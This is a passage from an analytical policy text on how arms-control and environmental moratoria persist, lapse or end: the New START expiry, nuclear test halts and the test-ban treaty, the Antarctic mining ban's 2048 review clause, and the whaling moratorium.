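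No binding cap on the two countries' strategic arsenals was in force between October 1977, when SALT I expired, and December 1994, when START I took effect, although they observed limits informally for the first nine of those years. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstated the continuity when it described the 2026 expiry as the end of more than five decades of binding limits. Sokov points out that by 2026, unlike in the earlier gap, no negotiations were under way or planned.

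### Russia's one-sided moratorium

Moscow's position looked contradictory at first. On 4 February 2026, the Russian Foreign Ministry said in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* that it considered the parties "no longer bound by any obligations or symmetrical declarations". A week later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, quotes him as calling this a "moratorium" declared by Putin. The next day, his ministry's spokeswoman said the 4 February statement still stood, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

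The two statements are compatible if the first is about Russia's legal obligations and the second is about its policy. Russia claimed the right to exceed the limits but chose not to for the moment. Its restraint resembled the Soviet position of December 1986 more than the parallel statements of 1977, because the United States made no matching promise. Lavrov said only that he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed the limits.

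By July, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was taking a harder tone, saying that Washington had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Lavrov's condition, however, had concerned US deployments rather than promises, so the refusal alone did not release Russia from its pledge. If Putin's original term still applies, the pledge runs until 5 February 2027.

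The public evidence on deployments consists mostly of statements and budgets. DiNanno said in February that the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. In 2025 Congress had set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, but the money could not be committed before March 2026, the month after the treaty expired. The Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich, interviewed for NSN's *Напоминание триады* in July 2026, thought that the United States would probably enlarge its arsenal but had not yet decided to. Russia was also modernising, and was testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo that New START had not covered. None of this proves that either side has deployed more than 1,550 warheads.

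Talks had not begun either. In October Putin said that Russia was ready to resume them "even tomorrow" but had received no answer, 5-tv.ru's *«На нет и суда нет»* reported. Ryabkov said that month that officials met only occasionally, on the sidelines of international gatherings, according to Interfax's *В МИД РФ заявили об отсутствии диалога с США*. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported that Peskov called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous but said future negotiations could not ignore the British and French arsenals. France had announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

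Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and mentioned no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

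### What observers can see without inspections

The two countries again rely mainly on national technical means, as they did in 1977. Satellites are much better now, and private analysts can buy detailed photographs, but New START limited warheads as well as launchers, and warheads are much harder to count.

| Object of interest | What outsiders can learn without inspections or data exchange |
|---|---|
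| New silos, submarines and bomber bases | Photographs usually show them during construction |
| Missile tests | Radars and heat sensors track the flight, but the telemetry may be encoded |
| Mobile missile launchers | Analysts can estimate the number, though shelters and forests hide some |
| Closed submarine tubes | Photographs cannot easily show whether a tube could fire a missile again |
| Warheads on a deployed missile | The nose cone hides them |
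| Warheads in storage | Photographs show the bunkers and the traffic around them, but not the contents |

An American submarine with 20 missiles carries 80 warheads at four per missile and 160 at eight, and it looks the same from above in either case. An intelligence agency may notice trucks leaving a storage site or more maintenance work than usual, and loading warheads across a whole fleet takes long enough to give some warning. But adding a few warheads at one base may leave no clear sign.

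Under New START, inspectors could visit a base at short notice up to ten times a year, choose a missile and count the covered objects under its nose cone. Suppose a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten. Each random choice would miss the cheating with probability 0.9, so ten choices would all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The inspectors would therefore have a 65 percent chance of catching it within a year and an 88 percent chance within two. The data exchange was essential because inspectors compared what they found with what the host had declared for that missile.

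Inspections did not settle every dispute. The United States had closed 56 submarine tubes and converted 41 B-52 bombers so that they would not count towards the limits. Russia said it could not accept these conversions as legitimate and that the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The plan to reopen the tubes gives some support to Moscow's worry that the conversions were reversible, though the treaty required only that a converted launcher be unable to fire a missile at the time.

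Legal protection for monitoring has also weakened. Like SALT I, New START prohibited interference with the other side's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and concealment that would impede verification. Those rules expired with the treaty, and Russia's moratorium covers only the numerical limits. The launch notifications agreed in 1988 continue, and Sokov writes that the Cold War arrangements for reducing risk still work. But they don't show how many warheads a missile carries.

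### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers staggered the end dates of its restrictions, but critics could still point to each date as a step towards a bomb. A UN arms embargo was to end after five years and restrictions on missiles after eight. Limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would begin to ease after ten years, and the caps on enrichment and uranium stocks would end after fifteen.

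The deal collapsed before most of these dates. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in mid-2019, more than eleven years before the enrichment caps were due to end.

The UN resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire on 18 October 2025. It included a "snapback" clause, under which earlier UN sanctions would return thirty days after a party complained of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single veto was enough to restore them. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025 and declared the sanctions restored a month later. Iran, Russia and China replied that the three European countries had lost the right to complain by failing to honour the deal themselves, and in October they declared that the resolution had expired. The Europeans held that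 the snapback had cancelled the expiry. No court or official had clear authority to settle the dispute, so Western governments enforce the restored UN sanctions while Russia and China treat them as void.

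## Nuclear test moratoria since 1985

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, and the nuclear powers then carried out well over a thousand of them. Between 1985 and 1996 the Soviet Union, France, the United States and China each announced a halt. Britain, which by then tested only in Nevada, stopped when the Americans did. The Soviet halt of 1985 ended after a year and a half and the French one after three years, but Russia, the United States and China have gone at least thirty years without a confirmed nuclear test.

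### The Soviet halt of 1985–1987

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. The Reagan administration declined to join and kept testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts that Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, first to 31 March 1986 and then until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet Union declared itself free of its commitment. But it did not test, and after the Chernobyl accident later that month Gorbachev renewed the halt until August, then extended it to 1 January 1987.

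The Soviet Union may have given up little by pausing its tests unilaterally. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quotes a British newsletter reporting a view within NATO that Moscow had finished the tests it needed for two new missiles, including the disputed SS-25, before the pause began. Moscow also gained politically. In an August 1986 paper held by the Reagan Library, American government analysts thought Gorbachev was mainly addressing Western critics of Reagan's refusal to join the moratorium. They added that he had made unusual efforts to justify the latest extension to the Soviet public.

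In a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, five senior Soviet officials recommended a return to nuclear testing (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They wrote that the moratorium had been of great political importance, but that the United States had tested 23 times during it and that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. To keep the goodwill the moratorium had created, they proposed testing at about the same rate as before it, waiting for the first American test of 1987, and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. They also suggested making the announcement on a Thursday, because Western media covered world events most fully at the end of the week.

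The Soviet government made its statement on 18 December 1986. By then it had counted 24 American tests, four of them unannounced, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The United States had been testing about every three weeks, so waiting for its next test would delay a Soviet resumption only briefly. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and had carried out 16 tests by mid-September, when the two governments agreed to open full negotiations on testing. The Soviet moratorium did not stop any American tests, but it may have helped bring about those negotiations.

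### The American law of 1992

Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, this time for one year, and Russia extended it after the Soviet Union broke up. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in 1992. The House of Representatives then voted for a one-year American halt that would end early if the former Soviet Union tested. George H. W. Bush's administration objected that a halt would postpone safety improvements to American weapons. In the Senate debate of August 1992, printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Bennett Johnston said that most American weapons lacked modern safety features and that all but one of the four or five tests planned for that year concerned safety.

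The compromise, called the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment after its sponsors, became section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (U.S. Congress, 1992). Bush signed the law on 2 October, nine days after the most recent American test. The amendment was part of a spending bill for energy and water projects, so he could not veto the testing halt without also vetoing their funding. The law divided the following years into three periods.

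| Period | Rule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | No underground tests | Limited testing becomes possible in July 1993 |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 15 tests, and no more than five in any reporting period | No tests, because the president must first send Congress a report |
| From October 1996 | No underground tests unless a foreign state tests | The ban continues |

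For the middle period, the president had to send Congress a report by 1 March each year with a schedule for talks with Russia, a plan for an international test ban by 30 September 1996, and a list of the tests needed to make the remaining warheads safer. Testing could begin 90 days later unless Congress passed a joint resolution of disapproval. A president can veto such a resolution, so a bare majority in Congress could not have stopped tests he wanted.

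A warhead qualified for testing only if it had been fitted with at least one modern safety feature: explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, a plutonium core that resists fire, or an improved system to prevent accidental detonation. In each reporting period, and within the same limit on tests, the president could also seek one test of a weapon's reliability, if he certified that it was vital to national security, and could let Britain carry out one test.

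Eisenhower's moratorium lapsed on its end date in 1959. But under the 1992 law, the restrictions became stricter after the last date, and any further testing required new legislation. In June 1996, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed an amendment that would have allowed some tests after the cut-off if the Senate had not approved a test ban treaty. The Senate set it aside by 53 votes to 45.

The August 1992 draft ended with an unconditional ban, and the exception for foreign tests came later. Outsiders can usually observe whether a foreign test has taken place, but the exception suits its purpose badly because any such test lifts the ban, however little it threatens the United States, and nothing in the law restores it. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6121* (2026) reproduces the clause, which is still in the US Code. On a plain reading, however, India's tests on 11 May 1998 ended the prohibition,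 and American restraint has since rested on policy and on the signature of an unratified treaty.

### Why the fifteen tests never took place

The nine-month halt expired five months after Bill Clinton became president. In *The President's Radio Address* (Clinton, 1993), he reported that a review had found the American arsenal safe and reliable. He said further tests could bring some improvements, but would lead other countries to resume testing and weaken American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He extended the halt until at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests", and told the Department of Energy to stay able to resume testing.

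China conducted a nuclear test three months later. Clinton had promised only to prepare for tests and ask Congress for approval if another country broke the moratorium, so he did not have to resume testing immediately. *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993) listed factors he would consider before deciding whether to test, including the effect of American tests on other countries and the progress of treaty negotiations. It also said he had ordered the Department of Energy to be ready to test in 1994.

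Clinton extended the halt again in March 1994, this time for a year. In January 1995 he extended it until a test ban treaty entered into force, on the assumption that countries would sign one before 30 September 1996. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Clinton Softens Stance On Nuclear Testing Ban* describes the 1995 decision as part of an effort to win support for making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. Under that treaty, most countries have given up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In May 1995 its members agreed to make it permanent and called for a test ban by the end of 1996.

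Clinton did not need a vote in Congress for any of these extensions, because the law allowed tests but did not require them. The United States could also ignore China's tests, because a few more of them did not threaten its lead. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) counts 1,030 American nuclear tests and 45 Chinese ones.

### The last French and Chinese tests

*Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (Medalia, 2006) reports that in January 1993 Mitterrand promised to continue the French halt as long as the United States and Russia continued theirs. Both halts were still in place in June 1995, when his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced eight tests in the South Pacific between September and May 1996. Like the Soviet Union in 1961, France resumed testing even though its stated condition for doing so had not been met. But Chirac gave nearly three months' notice and said when the series would end,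 and in August France promised to support a treaty banning tests of any size.

The UN General Assembly voted 85 to 18 in December to deplore the continued testing. France stopped in January 1996 after six of the eight planned tests, and Chirac declared its testing over for good. None of the countries observing a moratorium had resumed testing in response.

China did not join the halt until it had finished its test programme. It tested seven times between October 1993 and 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. France and China apparently treated the coming treaty as a deadline, much as the United States had carried out a series of tests just before its 1958 suspension. A permanent ban with a foreseeable start can encourage a burst of activity beforehand. By tolerating these tests, other governments got France and China to sign the treaty.

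### A treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and has no end date. Negotiators began work on it in January 1994 in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. India refused to sign unless the nuclear powers agreed to a timetable for giving up their weapons, and it blocked the text. Australia then took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. Countries began signing on 24 September, six days before the cut-off in the American law.

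One dispute was over whether to allow very small nuclear explosions. On 4 August 1995 the US Senate voted 56 to 44 to keep $50 million for hydronuclear tests, the kind of experiment Los Alamos had carried out during the earlier moratorium. A week later Clinton endorsed a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban such tests. Britain, France and Russia also backed zero yield. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the American government reads it as allowing subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

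The treaty enters into force only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Even if each country had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so is 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority required.

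Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, to put itself in the same position as the United States. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify for the treaty to take effect have not. Russia, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Signing still restrains a country a little, because signatories are generally expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose unless they make clear that they will not join.

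Clinton had tied the American halt to the treaty's entry into force. The treaty is still not in force, so a pause meant to last nine months now has no foreseeable end, although any president can reverse the policy.

### What monitors can detect now

About nine-tenths of the treaty's planned monitoring network is already running. The full design has 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that record very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. The United States helps pay for the network and requested $33 million for the 2016 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016).

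The treaty organisation now puts its detection threshold at about half a kiloton, whereas the network proposed in 1958 would have been reliable only at around 20 kilotons. Analysts now rely less on the first movement of the ground. They also compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong deep waves. Detecting radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test, can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear. The network was still incomplete in 2006 when it detected North Korea's first test, which most reports put at a kiloton or less.

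Ambiguous signals still cause disputes. American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test on 16 August 1997, but the administration formally dropped the claim in November. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which divided negotiators in the 1950s, but only once it is in force.

Decoupling also remains a problem. If a cavity weakened the signal fifty-fold, a 5-kiloton explosion would look like a 100-ton one, well below the threshold. American scientists recently imitated such a test in Nevada by setting off a large conventional explosive in a cavity about 300 metres underground. Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the aim was to improve detection of hidden tests like those American officials accuse China of conducting.

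### Maintaining weapons without testing

In the 1990s the American laboratories received money to maintain the country's weapons without nuclear tests. They take apart sample warheads to look for ageing, replace worn parts, photograph imploding mock-ups with powerful X-rays, and use data from past tests to check computer simulations. They also carry out subcritical experiments. They conducted the first in July 1997 and had completed 23 by August 2006. Russia announced seven of its own in less than four months in 1999 and 2000.

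The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued in 1995 that the stockpile could not be maintained without testing and that Clinton had in effect committed the country to unilateral disarmament. In December 1998 the secretaries of energy and defence reported that no safety or reliability concern required an underground test. George W. Bush's administration, unlike Clinton's, did not want the treaty, but it never tested either. The United States still has about 3,700 warheads. The programme for maintaining them without testing is less useful for proving radically new designs, so a government that wants those has more reason to test.

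Lower demand for tests makes a moratorium easier to keep. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if laboratory work cut the value of breaking the moratorium from 5 points to 3.5, the chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation would fall from 50 percent to (3.5 − 3)/(3.5 − 1), or 20 percent. But countries would benefit unevenly, because one that has conducted a thousand tests has far more data for its simulations than one that has conducted 45.

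Congress kept some readiness to resume testing in case it was needed. In 2003 the Senate passed a defence bill that required the Department of Energy, by October 2006, to be able to test within 18 months of a decision to do so. But Congress had given up Safeguard C, the ability to resume atmospheric tests, and the US Code now forbids spending money on it.

### Threats to resume since 2025

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both deny it. His energy secretary, whose department runs the Nevada site, said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin responded on 5 November with an order on preparing for Russian tests.

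The American accusations became more specific in February 2026. DiNanno, the State Department's arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide others like it. He also said China had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons. China rejected the accusation, and the treaty organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. That does not rule out a test, because the network could miss an explosion of a few hundred tons even without decoupling. But the United States has not published evidence that would let outsiders confirm the charge.

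No government has announced an explosive nuclear test since North Korea's on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 the gap became the longest since the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, on a blast in Nevada, noted that by October Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive testing.

Russia says it will not test unless the United States or another country does. According to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026), Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, repeated this in November 2026 and urged the nuclear powers to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria. He also thought it "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. Each side has made its restraint depend on the other's, which is fairly stable while both can see what the other is doing.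 But Trump's demand for equality refers to explosions that may be too small for outsiders to detect, so a mistaken accusation could end the moratorium as easily as a real test.

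## The Antarctic mining ban of 1991 and its 2048 review

The ban on mining in Antarctica is already in force, and any of 26 countries can block an amendment to end it by refusing to ratify the amendment. The nuclear test ban treaty has a similar ratification requirement, which lets any of 44 countries keep the treaty from taking effect.

The mining ban has no end date, though journalists often report one. CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018) reported that it runs until 2048. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) claimed that the treaty's members "could reject anti-mining regulation" that year and start extracting. The date comes from a review clause. From January 2048, some members may each request a conference on how the agreement is working. If none of them does, the ban continues, whereas a sunset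 clause would end it unless members renewed it.

### From voluntary restraint to a ban

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and froze the territorial claims of seven countries. Its negotiators thought it too early to regulate mining. In 1970, companies began asking whether they could prospect offshore, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the treaty's handbook. The decision was up to the consultative parties, the states that can vote at treaty meetings because they were original members or do substantial research in Antarctica.

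At the 1975 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, every government present urged states and individuals to refrain from commercial exploration and extraction. The 1977 meeting made this a formal recommendation, printed in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, as *Verdrag inzake Antarctica* (1978). Governments were to urge restraint "while making progress towards the timely adoption of an agreed regime" for mining. The pause had no end date. It was to last until governments agreed on rules for mining, and lifting it did not require a finding that mining was safe. Scientists had advised that the risks were great but did not rule out mining from the start.

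The rules took another eleven years. In 1981 the consultative parties agreed to negotiate them, and on 2 June 1988 they concluded the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. It divided mining into three stages. Prospecting meant surveys and shallow drilling, normally to no more than 25 metres. Exploration meant evaluating a particular deposit, and development meant extracting from it. Both later stages needed an approved management scheme.

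The convention would have replaced a pause on all mining with demanding conditions for each project. No activity could begin until the parties had enough information to judge that it would not cause significant harm to air, water, wildlife or climate. They also had to be satisfied that safe technology existed and that someone could monitor the effects and respond to an accident. Operators would have been liable for environmental damage even if they were not at fault.

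It could take effect only if all seven countries with territorial claims joined. In 1989 Australia and France refused, and no country ever ratified it. The two countries pushed instead for comprehensive environmental protection, as Tracey describes in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, an article from the Australian Antarctic Division. Read literally, the 1977 recommendation called for restraint only while governments were making progress towards mining rules. After 1989 they no longer were, but no country started mining.

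The Australian and French campaign led to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol, which opened for signature on 4 October 1991. All 26 countries that were then consultative parties had to ratify it, and it entered into force on 14 January 1998.

The United States had resisted a permanent ban. Its chief negotiator, Curtis Bohlen, said in 1991 that "we should not foreclose the right of future generations to make decisions" (Daily Maverick, *Antarctica Day 2024*, 2024). A congressional committee wrote the following year that the United States had made a withdrawal clause a condition of signing. This fits Koremenos's argument that states accept a restraint more readily if they can revisit it. But the negotiators kept the ban itself indefinite and limited only how states could leave it.

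### How the ban could end

Article 7 of the Protocol is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 25 provides two ways to change it.

The consultative parties, now 29, can amend the Protocol at any time, before or after 2048, if they all agree and all ratify the change. They could use this route to lift the mining ban early. Until 2048 it is the only way to amend the Protocol, according to the British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013).

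The second route opens on 14 January 2048, 50 years after the Protocol entered into force. Any consultative party can then request a review conference, which must take place "as soon as practicable". To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of all the Protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the 26 original consultative parties. With the 42 parties the Protocol had in 2024, that means at least 22 votes, including at least 20 from the original 26. Seven of the 26 could therefore block adoption.

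An adopted amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26. The second requirement is much harder to meet. There are now 29 consultative parties, so ratification by the original 26 would also satisfy the three-quarters requirement. Each of the 26 has a veto under this route, including the United States, Russia, China and all seven countries that claim Antarctic territory. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine do not, because they became consultative parties later.

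Article 25 also keeps the mining ban in place unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. The regime must include an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and must protect the interests of both the countries that claim territory and those that reject the claims. Any amendment to Article 7 proposed at the review conference has to include such a regime, so delegates could not vote to delete the ban without first solving the problem that kept the 1988 convention from taking effect.

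The ban's weak point is its withdrawal clause. If an amendment to the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, effective two years later. A country that leaves is no longer bound by the ban, whether or not a mining regime exists. Even a country that voted for the amendment and then caused the delay by refusing to ratify it could leave this way.

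But a country can withdraw only if an amendment has been adopted. Requesting a review that produces no amendment gives it no right to leave, even if its proposal fails by one vote. The Protocol has no other withdrawal clause, and because its drafters made this one so narrow, it would be hard to argue that they also intended a broader right to withdraw.

### A request in January 2048

Suppose a country requests a review on the first possible day because it wants to mine. In a very quick case, diplomats have already drafted a mining regime, the conference adopts it within a year, and all 26 countries ratify it two years later. In a slower case, based on past agreements, negotiation would take six years, as it did for the 1988 convention, and ratification would take six years and three months, as it did for the Protocol.

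| Step | Very quick case | Pace of past agreements |
|---|---|---|
| A consultative party requests a conference | January 2048 | January 2048 |
| The conference adopts an amendment with a mining regime | January 2049 | January 2054 |
| All 26 have ratified, and the ban ends | January 2051 | April 2060 |
| If they have not, parties may give notice of withdrawal | January 2052 | January 2057 |
| The first withdrawal takes effect | January 2054 | January 2059 |

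In the quick case, the ban could end in 2051. If one of the 26 refused to ratify, the ban would stay in force, but the country that wanted to mine could leave the Protocol in January 2054. Mining would start later still in either case. Under the new regime, a company would need approval for its project before building anything. A country that had left the Protocol would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty and would probably face protests from whichever government claimed the site.

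In the slower case, parties could leave more than a year before the amendment took effect. Article 25 allows three years for an amendment to enter into force, and the Protocol itself took twice that long. Adopting any amendment to the ban would therefore probably allow parties to withdraw, even if every government intended to ratify it. So supporters of the ban have a reason to vote against even a very strict mining regime at the conference.

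### Surveys and the exception for science

The more immediate dispute is over what counts as scientific research. A seismic survey, in which a ship sends sound waves into the seabed and records the echoes, can reveal the history of a continent or the location of oil. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* describes some research methods as "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. Research differs from prospecting in its openness, because the Antarctic Treaty requires countries to announce expeditions in advance and make scientific results freely available.

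Russia's survey ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* belongs to Rosgeo, the state mineral exploration company, and has often sailed to Antarctica via Cape Town. According to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025), Russia takes credit for most of the marine surveys of a potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas off East Antarctica. That would equal about fifteen years of world oil consumption, but it is an estimate of what the rocks might contain, not of what could be profitably extracted. Russia and South Africa say the voyages are lawful research. The Democratic Alliance, a party in South Africa's coalition government, calls them a breach of the Protocol.

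The United States has put the ship under energy sanctions, whose stated purpose was to constrain Russia's future energy and mining projects abroad. Daily Maverick reads too much into the sanctions when it takes them as an American admission that the ship's voyages are not ordinary research. A better test would be whether other countries' scientists can freely obtain all the survey data. Rosgeo's ownership and its publicly expressed interest in the tonnage are reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove a breach.

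Suspicion of China is based more on its growing network of Antarctic stations and its opposition to new conservation measures. At the consultative meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, China and Russia blocked a proposal to give emperor penguins special protection, according to Jiji Press's *La Conférence internationale sur l'Antarctique s'achève sur de nombreux désaccords*. Neither the stations nor the opposition shows that China intends to mine.

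Consultative parties can inspect one another's stations and equipment, and the inspection reports become public. The United States visited Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in January 2026, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). Ships are harder to check because the treaty allows inspections of them only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica. A ship that surveys the seabed without loading or unloading there can avoid inspection.

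The Protocol has stronger procedures for settling disputes than the American and Soviet arms agreements had. The commission that handled SALT complaints could not rule on them, but if a disagreement over the mining ban lasts twelve months, either side can take it to arbitration or, if both have agreed, to the International Court of Justice. No government has done so over the Russian surveys. Governments discuss the surveys largely in private because the consultative meetings are closed. The meeting reports used to take months to appear, though Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026) notes that the Hiroshima report came out within a month.

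### Does 2048 invite a challenge?

The consultative parties have tried to correct the belief that the ban expires. According to MercoPress (2016), they unanimously adopted an American resolution in 2016 declaring a "firm commitment to retain and continue to implement" the ban, partly in response to inaccurate press reports. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) and the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* also correct this belief. In 2023 the parties reaffirmed the ban in another resolution and in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Helsinki Declaration on Climate Change and the Antarctic*. An American official said a record three-quarters of the consultative parties had sponsored the proposal for the 2023 resolution.

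These texts are not legally binding and give little indication of what governments will want in 2048, but they make it awkward for any signatory to argue that the ban was always temporary. The Hiroshima communiqué of May 2026 reaffirmed peaceful use and scientific cooperation without mentioning mining. That omission is weak evidence of a change, because the communiqué is the host's short summary of a meeting mainly about other matters.

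Daily Maverick argues that the official reassurances hide a real risk. One country can start a review, and the outlet calls the claim that lifting the ban after 2048 would require consensus a "dangerous half-truth". A majority can indeed adopt an amendment, but it cannot take effect without the agreement of all 26 original consultative parties, so the real danger is that a country withdraws after an amendment is adopted. The outlet also warns that a review could reopen the dispute over territorial claims and distract from the melting ice. A country might therefore use the threat of a review to win concessions on something else, even if it had no prospect of lifting the ban.

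Alan Hemmings and Patrick Flamm, two researchers who share some of this concern, proposed in 2022 that the parties permanently rule out oil and gas extraction by adopting a binding measure at one of their regular meetings. They did not include other minerals, to make agreement easier. Their plan would still need the consent of every consultative party, including Russia and China.

ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, from a coalition of environmental groups, considers any change in 2048 very unlikely because the requirements are so strict. The parties' record on ratification supports this. In 2005 they adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies, and twenty years later nine consultative parties had still not approved it, including the United States, China, India and Japan. If an annex on clean-up costs can take that long, a mining treaty is unlikely to win quick approval from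 all 26. However, once a conference had adopted an amendment, slow ratification would also let parties withdraw from the Protocol.

The 2048 review date has a precedent in a similar clause of the Antarctic Treaty, which has allowed any consultative party to request a review conference since June 1991. None has done so. The parties may have been content with the treaty, or they may have been afraid of what a conference would reopen, which would also be a reason not to request one in 2048.

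The procedure makes it unlikely that the ban will end by amendment, and a lawful withdrawal would first need the votes of 20 of the original 26. But nobody has had a strong commercial reason to test the ban. Drilling in remote, ice-filled seas would be expensive, and the distance may have protected Antarctica as much as the law has. If the commercial case became stronger, a government might break the ban or leave unlawfully, and Article 25 could not physically stop it.

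### The whaling moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling shows what can happen when a promised review date arrives. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for its member states, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting other limits.

The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits only with three-quarters of the votes cast. The whaling moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, so it needed 24. Lifting it takes the same majority, which no proposal has won since the Commission kept the limits at zero in 1990. In 1994 members accepted a scientific method for calculating safe catches, but they never agreed on the inspections and other rules that were to go with it. As in Antarctica, the ban stays in place unless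 its opponents can assemble a large majority.

A member of the whaling convention can exempt itself from a new catch limit by objecting in time. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The Madrid Protocol does not allow reservations, so its members cannot exempt themselves in this way. A country can also leave the whaling convention without waiting for a failed amendment. In 2018 the Commission voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

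## Laws that suspend one technology: nuclear plants, modified crops and cryptocurrency mining

A single country or state can suspend a technology by forbidding its officials to approve it. California did this for new nuclear plants in 1976, Switzerland for genetically modified crops in 2005, and New York for some cryptocurrency mining in 2022. California's ban, now fifty years old, has a condition for lifting it but no end date. Switzerland's moratorium was originally set for five years, and parliament has extended it five times. New York's expired after two years, apparently before the state had finished the accompanying study.

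### California's waste condition

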